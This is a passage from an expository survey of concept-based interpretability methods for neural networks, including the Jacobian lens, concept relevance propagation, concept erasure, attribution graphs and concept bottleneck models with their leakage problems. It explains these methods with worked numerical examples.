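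In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic approached the naming problem from the other end. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with the words and searched for a direction for each. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

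$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here *h* is the activation at a position in the text. The model's output matrix turns final activations into scores for tokens, and multiplying *J*ℓ by this matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving *h* along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. The average is needed because the effect in any single text depends on what the model is writing.

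The directions have names, and the researchers tested whether the model uses them. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" showed up in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it, rather than that the "ant" direction already contained the number 6.

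These nameable concepts make up a small part of the model's activity. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues also computed ordinary concept directions from average activations and split each into a part that the lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance. Yet when the researchers asked the model to think of something and name it, and swapped in another concept's first part, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

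The remainder still matters for other tasks. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. It evidently had information about the language that the replacement did not change. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width although no number appeared among the lens's top words. When asked for the line's length, it gave the number, which the lens then showed.

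This complicates the search for concepts with autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder directions point the same way as the lens directions, and that most of the others concern grammar and bookkeeping. A direction without a good name may therefore be a failure of the autoencoder, or it may represent something the model uses but cannot report. Discarding every direction with a low naming score would remove both kinds.

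The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot interpret some of the later ones. In a test with 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital or language, swapping one concept for another gave the correct new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak before the swap. The lens also returns an unordered list, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" learns that these concepts are present but not how the model combines them.

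## Crediting a prediction to concepts and to their combinations

Once a concept is matched to a unit or direction in a network, an attribution method can score it as it would a pixel or a word. Two concepts can also affect a prediction jointly, as the words "not" and "bad" do in "not bad". However, masking a word leaves the other words intact, whereas removing a concept can change the strength of others in the same layer because they share activations.

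### A separate heatmap for each concept

In many image networks, a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the picture, and its outputs form a channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat each channel as one concept. Their method, CRP for short, passes relevance backwards in the usual way but lets it through a chosen layer only at the channels the user selects:

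$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,[\,j\in\theta\,]\,R_j$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* sent to neuron *j* during the prediction, *z*ⱼ is the total that *j* received, and *R*ⱼ is the relevance of *j*. The square bracket is 1 if *j* belongs to the selected channels θ and 0 otherwise.

In the small layer from the account of relevance propagation, the two lower neurons had relevances of 4 and 0 when γ = 0. If only the relevance of upper neuron A passes down, they get 3 and −2, and if only that of B does, they get 1 and 2. Separating the two shows that the second neuron's zero was the sum of two opposite effects. In an image, the maps for all the channels in a layer likewise add up to the ordinary heatmap, and the values in each map add up to the total contribution of its channel.

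The map shows where a channel mattered, but a person still has to work out what the channel detects, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, because a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. In one network, four filters all responded to buttons and keys. When the network recognised a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour and the one for keyboard layouts counted against. For a laptop, it was the other way round. Activations alone would have suggested that the filters were redundant.

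For a photograph of a northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, as it did for almost every bird. CRP separated the heatmap into channels that the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes", plus two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. This is close to the explanation Samek asked for, although the researchers chose the names by interpreting example pictures.

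CRP can also trace relevance from one channel down to the channels that feed it, which shows how concepts build on one another across layers. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. If the user selects two channels in the same layer, the formula simply adds their maps, so CRP gives no joint score to the two concepts.

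### A watermark on a safe

The researchers used CRP to examine why VGG-16 recognised a photograph of a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. The pictures that most activated the relevant filters suggested white strokes in general, while the pictures chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters.

They then switched off the 20 most relevant filters in that region one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it still recognised the safe. Without this check, a bright heatmap might have led someone to conclude that the network recognised only the watermark. The check covers only one photograph, though.

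Achtibat and colleagues then searched in the opposite direction, from one of these filters to other classes in which it had high relevance. They found similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye, in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it would remove the unintended cue but could damage these legitimate uses, so they suggest correcting the network class by class.

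A user study used two networks, one trained to rely on a thick black border around the image and the other trained to ignore it. Each group of 25 people saw explanations from one method and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
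| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. CRP did best by a wide margin, but participants rated it the least clear of the five methods tested. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. The participants knew which cue to look for, so the study measures how well people can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a watermark nobody expected.

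### Concepts as players

CRP starts from the network's own channels, but the channels someone has examined may not be enough to explain a prediction. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced completeness, a measure of how well the model's predictions can be recovered from the scores of a set of concepts alone. Its method searches for a set of concepts that is both complete and easy to interpret.

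ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts by treating them as the players in a Shapley game. It keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the masked score *v*(*S*) with the completeness of the concepts in *S*.

The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set but, as with words, they don't show joint effects. Suppose "stripes" and "black-and-white pattern" each have a completeness of 0.8 alone and 0.8 together, because they provide the same information. Each gets a score of 0.4. Two other concepts with a completeness of 0 alone and 0.8 together would also get 0.4 each, even though both are needed to reach 0.8, while either "stripes" or "black-and-white pattern" is enough by itself.

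Completeness also measures how well predictions can be recovered from the concept scores, whether or not the network uses those concepts. In the red triangles example, a score for "red" would recover the predictions of a network that uses only shape.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, brought many such methods into one framework. They describe finding concepts as dictionary learning, the search for directions whose weighted sums reproduce the activations, and scoring concepts as a general form of attribution. To see why, write a layer's activation as a sum of concept directions *w*ᵢ in amounts *u*ᵢ, and let *h* be the rest of the network. The output is then a function of the amounts:

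$$F(u)=h\Bigl(\sum_i u_i w_i\Bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}=\nabla h\cdot w_i$$

Any method that scores the inputs of a function can score the concepts in *F*. The derivative on the right is the sensitivity that TCAV computes for each image, so TCAV is a gradient method applied to a layer of concepts.

It therefore shares the gradient's weakness. Once extra stripes no longer raise the zebra score, the sensitivity is zero, even though removing the stripes would lower the score. Integrated gradients, Shapley values or simple removal would all detect the effect, but they again require a baseline. Zero is an obvious choice for a missing concept, but removing several concepts may leave an activation unlike anything the network normally produces.

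### Stripes and the shape of a horse

The formula for an interaction stays the same when the units are concepts. Suppose a network's zebra score depends on two concepts as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Concepts present | Zebra score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| stripes | 1 |
| horse shape | 1 |
| both | 6 |

The joint term, or Harsanyi dividend, is 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. Two thirds of the score comes from the combination, which is sensible because neither a striped shirt nor a brown horse is a zebra. Stripes and horse shape each have a Shapley value of 3. A second network that gives 3 points for stripes, 3 for a horse shape and 6 for both has the same Shapley values but no interaction. This difference affects the score for a photograph of a striped shirt, which is 1 in the first network and 3 in the second.

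An interaction between concepts is easier to interpret than one between image patches, because "stripes and horse shape" means the same thing in every photograph. Getting the four scores is harder. One way is to take a single photograph of a zebra and remove the concepts from the model's activations. Comparing photographs of shirts, horses and zebras instead would also change much more than the two concepts.

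### Removing one concept can remove part of another

Suppose a layer has two units, and the direction for stripes is (1, 0) and the direction for a horse shape is (0.6, 0.8). The activation for the zebra is the sum of the two directions, (1.6, 0.8). The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, which is 1.6 for both concepts.

A common way to erase stripes is to project them out, which means subtracting the component along their direction. This leaves (0, 0.8), so the reading for stripes is 0. But the reading for the horse shape also falls, from 1.6 to 0.64, because the two directions overlap.

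Suppose the rest of the network just adds the two readings, so the concepts do not interact. The output is 3.2 for the full activation, 0.64 with either concept projected out and 0 with both removed. The formula still gives a joint term of 3.2 − 0.64 − 0.64 + 0 = 1.92, which comes entirely from the overlap of the two directions.

Other ways of erasing the concept avoid this particular error. One is to subtract the amount of the concept, here one part of (1, 0), so that exactly one part of the horse shape remains. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, propose another, which sets the readings of the erased concepts to zero and holds the other readings fixed:

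$$r=z-CG^{+}(C^{\mathsf T}z-t),\qquad G=C^{\mathsf T}C$$

Here *z* is the original activation, *r* is the new one, the columns of *C* are the concept directions, and *t* lists the readings the user wants. The pseudoinverse of *G*, written *G*⁺, corrects for the overlap between directions.

| How to remove stripes | Activation left | Reading for stripes | Reading for horse shape | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
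| Project out the direction | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Subtract the amount | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold the other reading fixed | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Both alternatives correctly show no interaction in this network, but each has a drawback. Subtracting the amount leaves a reading of 0.6 for stripes, so a detector that uses the dot product would still detect stripes. Holding the other reading fixed produces (0, 2), which contains 2.5 parts of the horse shape and −1.5 parts of stripes. A later layer that responds to amounts instead of readings would receive a strongly exaggerated horse shape.

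LEACE, a 2023 method by Nora Belrose and colleagues, uses labelled data to erase a concept from a model's activations. It changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards. If most striped things in the data are also horse-shaped, erasing the stripes also erases part of the horse shape. A joint score for two concepts therefore means little unless the researcher reports how they separated the concepts and how far the concepts' directions overlap.

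### The smallest sets that settle a prediction

Canizales and colleagues erase sets of concepts and check whether the prediction changes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the prediction whatever else is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction while all the other concepts remain.

Suppose the network answers "zebra" when the score is above 2. With scores of 1 for stripes, 1 for the horse shape and 6 for both, the only abductive explanation is the pair. The two contrastive explanations are "stripes" and "horse shape", because erasing either changes the answer. In the network that scores 3, 3 and 6, either concept alone is sufficient, and only erasing both changes the answer. Unlike the Shapley values, these explanations distinguish "and" from "or", but they don't show how large an effect is.

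The concept directions come from CLIP, which places captions and images in a common space, so the researchers can turn a word such as "harbour" into a direction without collecting labelled pictures. A linear map connects CLIP's space to the activations of the network under study. The researchers erase concepts in CLIP's space, map the result back to the network's activations and check whether the prediction changes.

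A vocabulary of 200 concepts has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, too many to test. The researchers therefore assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. Under this assumption, one run with all other concepts erased is enough to test whether a set is sufficient, because restoring any of them would not change the result. They report evidence for the assumption, but it may not hold for concepts that count against a class. Suppose a network classifies an image as "husky" from the fur alone, switches to "wolf" when snow is also present, and switches back when a collar is added. The test would count fur as sufficient, even though restoring the snow without the collar changes the prediction.

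The experiments covered CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on everyday photographs and satellite images. One image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few explanations applied to many images. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, such as correctly recognising cars or mistaking lakes for pasture, the best erasure method needed at most five explanations to cover all the images. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. For example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships.

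The number of explanations found depended on the erasure method. For correctly recognised cars, the same search found on average about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image with the method that holds other readings fixed, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE, which rebuilds the activation from a few concepts. Limits on computing time account for some of the difference, so these counts don't include every explanation that exists. Even so, a list of minimal sets depends on both the network and the erasure method.

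Some explanations looked absurd. "Fairy" was sufficient for recognising fields of annual crops, and the concepts for a ship included "sausage" alongside "boat", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that the network relies on irrelevant concepts, but they may have other causes. The formula changes only the part of an activation that the concept directions can express, so information outside the vocabulary may provide most of the evidence for a field, with "fairy" adding just enough to settle the prediction. The direction for "fairy" may also overlap with that of something in the field. Editing pictures of fields would help to decide between these interpretations.

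### Changing the concept in the picture

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make their changes outside the network. Their framework has three parts: the model to be explained, a generator that turns a list of concepts into an input such as a photograph, and a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. To score a concept, they use the probability of sufficiency:

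$$\mathrm{PS}=P\bigl(\hat y_{\,do(z=1)}=1\mid z=0,\ \hat y=0\bigr)$$

The probability of sufficiency applies to cases where the concept *z* is absent and the model does not answer *ŷ* = 1. It is the probability that adding the concept, while keeping all unrelated circumstances the same, would make the model give that answer. Suppose a classifier does not label any of 100 portraits of people without grey hair as "old". If giving each person grey hair would change 30 of the labels to "old", the probability of sufficiency is 0.3.

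The causal model matters when one concept affects another. Ageing tends to turn people's hair grey, but changing their hair colour does not change their age. The score for age therefore includes the part of its effect that passes through hair colour. Erasing an "age" direction from the activations would include that part only if the age and hair-colour directions happened to overlap, which has nothing to do with how people age.

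This gives the question of what would have happened a clear meaning, but it depends on two more models, the generator and the causal model. If the generator also adds wrinkles whenever it adds grey hair, the score for hair includes the effect of the wrinkles. If the causal model lacks the arrow from age to hair, the score for age is too low. If the data don't fully determine the causal relationships, the framework can return a range instead of a single number. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate it as a proof of concept on classifiers for CelebA, a collection of portraits.

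### From concept to concept in a language model

A concept's score gives its effect on the answer but not the steps in between. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, trace these steps for one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its units reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The researchers name the units based on the texts that activate them.

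The graph contains the active units, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs. It also has error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a unit *s* to a later unit *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of all the direct connections from *s* to *t*. The total input of each unit is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The researchers get this simple sum by holding fixed the model's attention, which decides what information moves from one token to another.

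Although the edges add up, concepts can still interact, because a unit becomes active only above a threshold. In an invented example, two edges each supply 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Either edge alone produces an activation of 0, and the two together produce 2, so the whole effect comes from their combination. The graph shows two equal edges, so a reader has to know the threshold to see that the unit needs both.

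Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained two paths to "Austin". One went from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin", and the other went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". They tested the longer path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" units weakened the "Texas" units, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" units with "California" units changed the answer to Sacramento.

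### How much the graphs account for

If the transcoder completely replaces the MLP layers, without error nodes, the resulting model can be compared with the original. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

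*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two other scores that apply to a graph with its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that travels along paths without error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, provides figures for two small open models.

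| Graphs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| The same prompt, with a separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, average over 100 prompts | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The rows use different models and prompts, so they do not show progress over time. Errors that compound along a path can explain the gap between the two columns. If each step loses 10% of the influence to errors, 0.9⁵, or 59%, is left after five steps.

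Neither score shows that the graph follows the original model's mechanism, because the error nodes make the substitute reproduce the original output exactly for that prompt, whatever mechanism it uses. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed units and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted and measured effects of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. The two models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

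*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as sparse versions of the model's original neurons, but that the full replacement model's output probabilities were much further from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat a simpler baseline that only switched off weakly active neurons. The advantage of learned units may therefore depend on how carefully researchers prepare the neurons for comparison.

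Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs can also miss how the model reached an answer. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a unit that marked B as correct. It could not show how the model had recognised 1945, because attention had carried that information. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the cases they published as successes.

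*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) collected 57 model failures in instruction following, programming and mathematics, and examined the attribution graphs of 23. Some patterns recurred, such as which layers mattered most, but the failures did not fall into clearly separate types based on the structure of their graphs. A person still had to interpret the graphs case by case.

### Why claims about concepts need interventions

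Several of these methods change the network and observe what happens, while others only measure what its activations contain. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match their claims to the kind of method they use. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions to make this distinction.

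For the zebra, an association means that a classifier can detect stripes in the network's activations for pictures that the network labels as zebras. An intervention means that erasing the stripes direction lowers the zebra score on average over a set of pictures. A counterfactual describes whether the network would still have labeled the animal in one particular picture as a zebra if it had no stripes. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, a classifier can detect concepts that the network does not use.

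People often conclude too much from a successful intervention, which may show that a concept is sufficient for a prediction without showing that it is necessary. If adding stripes to the activations turns "horse" into "zebra", stripes are sufficient in that setting, but the network could also recognise zebras by their manes. Similarly, showing that the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" works does not rule out a second path.

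Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the internal workings of models in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results. A verb such as "encodes" may mean only that a classifier can detect some information in the model, but many readers will take it to mean that the model uses that information. The count comes from a pilot study and depends on how the annotators interpreted such verbs.

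Neel Nanda and colleagues are more pragmatic and would judge interpretability by measurable success on tasks chosen to resemble the real goal, whether or not anyone has identified the true internal variables. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to find watermarks in a dataset, since CRP only has to find them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task gives no reason to expect success elsewhere unless the method has picked out something that still matters there. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed.

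The case for interventions is strong. A researcher can run the same picture through the network twice, once with an altered activation, and see exactly what the alteration does. But the researcher can't tell from this comparison whether the alteration removed only stripes. In the erasure example, the intervention projected out a direction and produced an interaction of 1.92 in a network that had none.

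A claim about a concept is therefore more convincing if it holds up under several kinds of change. For stripes and the horse shape, a researcher could erase each direction in more than one way, check the readings of related concepts afterwards, and edit the photograph by painting over the stripes. Kauffmann and colleagues edited images directly when they added a logo to every picture of a truck. If the joint term stays near 4 under all these changes, overlapping directions are an unlikely explanation, but if it appears under only one method of erasure, the first explanation to check is that the method produced it.

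## Models that must answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, then computes the answer from those scores alone. A researcher can therefore remove "stripes" by setting its score to zero. In a network trained without separate concept scores, erasing "stripes" from the activations may also erase part of "horse shape", because nothing in the training kept the two concepts apart.

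Researchers had used this design in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapted it to modern neural networks. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match labels that people supplied. If *g* computes the concept scores and *f* computes the answer from them, the whole model is

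$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

### Correcting one concept

One of their two tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Suppose the final step uses only two of them, with these invented weights:

$$\text{severity}=0.2+1.2\times\text{narrowing}+1.0\times\text{bone spur}$$

For one X-ray, the model gives narrowing a score of 0.5 and bone spur a score of 0.9, so the predicted severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The prediction falls to 0.8 without retraining. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention.

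An intervention changes the model's score for a concept, not the patient's condition. For example, if swelling often accompanies severe arthritis, correcting a wrong swelling score can make the model's arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concept labels and the second learns to compute the answer from the true labels. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

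$$L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where the two terms measure the errors in the answer and in the concepts. A small λ lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for a better answer.

The second task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
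| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate on the X-rays, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, even the joint model made more mistakes than the ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second part had learned from true concept labels. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes this to the second part learning from perfect concepts but receiving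 noisy predictions in use.

These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues also gave every member of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A model can then recognise a crow by its beak and infer that its wings are black without looking at them.

In one joint model for the X-rays (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Correcting the concepts should not make the answer worse unless the final step was using the predicted scores for information other than the concepts.

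### A score for "has wings" that identifies the bird

Suppose a model must distinguish three equally common birds, and one of its concepts is "has wings". Its true value is 1 for all three, so it cannot help tell them apart. After joint training, the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Bird | True value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 0.91 |
| crow | 1 | 0.95 |
| owl | 1 | 0.99 |

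If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept "has wings" is 100% accurate. But the final step can also get every species right by answering "robin" below 0.93, "crow" from 0.93 to 0.97 and "owl" above 0.97. A user who reads the explanation will conclude that the model recognised a robin by its wings. If the user replaces the robin's score of 0.91 with the true value, 1, the answer changes to "owl".

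Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the answer that doesn't belong to the concept. It is especially likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using only concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training rewards the model for encoding signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

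### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ*, the concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c,y)-I(c,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the bird example, the true value of "has wings" gives no information about the species and the score gives all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure compares what two concept scores reveal about each other with what the true concepts do.

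A serious leak can go undetected if researchers check only ordinary accuracy. Two models for an artificial dataset predicted concepts with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy, and answers with 99.0% and 99.1% accuracy. The researchers then replaced all the concepts with their true values and compared each model's accuracy with that of a final step trained on true concepts. The first model matched it, but the second was 30 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets and variants, CTL had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this loss of accuracy, higher in every case than that of an older measure.

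Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that good results after interventions do not rule out leakage, so the correlation compares one imperfect measure with another. CTL also examines concepts one at a time. If the species depended on whether the last digits of two scores matched, each score alone could reveal nothing and CTL would be 0. Measures based on groups of concepts can detect such cases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the learned scores predict the answer better than the true values do. In one of its examples, the score for "young" contains the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

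In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage estimate depends on the classifier used to extract the information. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

A low CTL score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each in a single training run. The plain bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, and one that represents each concept by a list of numbers had a CTL of 0.098. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts need not carry hidden information.

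### Reducing the leak

The most direct remedy is to train the two parts separately and round each concept to 0 or 1. In the bird example, all three scores become 1 and the hidden information disappears. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in such models. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2021 study as finding that binary concepts leaked more than graded ones. Differences in training might explain the conflicting results, since a jointly trained model could still encode the answer in the pattern of concepts it gets wrong.

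Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between a clear bone spur and a possible one. Raising λ is gentler, and in Parisini and colleagues' experiments it reduced leakage but never eliminated it. With λ above about 10, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more again.

Other designs carry the extra information separately, either by adding unnamed concepts to the list or by feeding the image directly into the final step. That information then doesn't have to be encoded in "has wings", but the named concepts alone no longer determine the answer. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a direct route from the image prevents clean interventions, because it may carry the same concept the user is trying to correct.

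### What the final step can express

The final step for the birds was a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. This calculation is easy to read, but it has no terms that combine concepts. If stripes alone and a horse shape alone each leave the zebra score at 0, the two together must also leave it at 0. The layer's score therefore cannot represent the rule that stripes count only if there is a horse shape.

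A threshold solves the simplest cases. The model can add the two concepts and answer "zebra" if the sum exceeds 1.5, which requires both. But this fails when one concept reverses the effect of another. Take the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", with the concepts "negation" and "negative word". The first and last phrases are positive and the other two negative. With a constant *b* and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a linear layer would need

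$$b>0,\quad b+w_1+w_2>0,\quad b+w_1<0,\quad b+w_2<0$$

Adding the first two conditions makes 2*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ positive, while adding the last two makes it negative, so no weights work.

For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as the final step, which can represent such reversals. Interventions also worked better with this network than with a linear layer, though the researchers could not explain why. However, no single weight in the network describes what a concept does, so a user again has to compute interactions. Ten concepts have only 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute a masked score for each.

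A decision tree shows its conditions, for example "if striped and horse-shaped, then zebra". Sinha and Zhang list several concept models that use trees. A short tree is easier to read than a network, but a tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endings. A tree also treats a score just above a threshold the same as a score of 1.

Concept embedding models keep the final layer linear but replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers, its embedding. The model computes one embedding for the concept being present and another for its being absent, then mixes them according to the predicted probability *p*:

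$$\hat{\mathbf c}=p\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{+}+(1-p)\,\hat{\mathbf c}^{-}$$

To correct a concept, a user sets *p* to 0 or 1. Both embeddings depend on the input, so the embedding for "negative word" can also record whether there is a negation, which lets a linear layer get "not bad" right. But the embedding for a concept in a bird photograph can also record the bird's species. Two photographs with identical concept probabilities may therefore get different answers, and the visible explanation won't show why.

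These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and their creators presented them as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues disagree, concluding that the accuracy comes mainly from the additional information in the embeddings. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that embedding models may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks.

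### Who supplies the labels

Labelling 112 attributes in 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. For X-rays, radiologists have to make the judgements. Koh and colleagues point out that the labelling can still be worthwhile if better labels reduce the number of X-rays needed, since a doctor may already be looking at the image.

Language models can now do much of this work by suggesting useful concepts for a task and labelling examples. Vision-language models such as CLIP can label photographs with phrases like "red wings". This makes long lists of concepts practical, but each concept then means whatever the labelling model applies it to. If CLIP gives "red wings" a high score whenever the background is red, a bottleneck trained on its scores will learn the same mistake. Leakage measures would not reveal this, because they are calculated as if the labels were correct.

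In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with a few broad concept labels and find more specific concepts automatically. They first train a concept embedding model on a concept such as "contains vegetables". The model's embeddings distinguish onions from carrots, although nobody labelled either. They then train two sparse autoencoders to find directions in these embeddings, one using the images where the model predicts vegetables and the other using the rest. Each direction becomes a new sub-concept, and a person works out its meaning from the images that activate it most.

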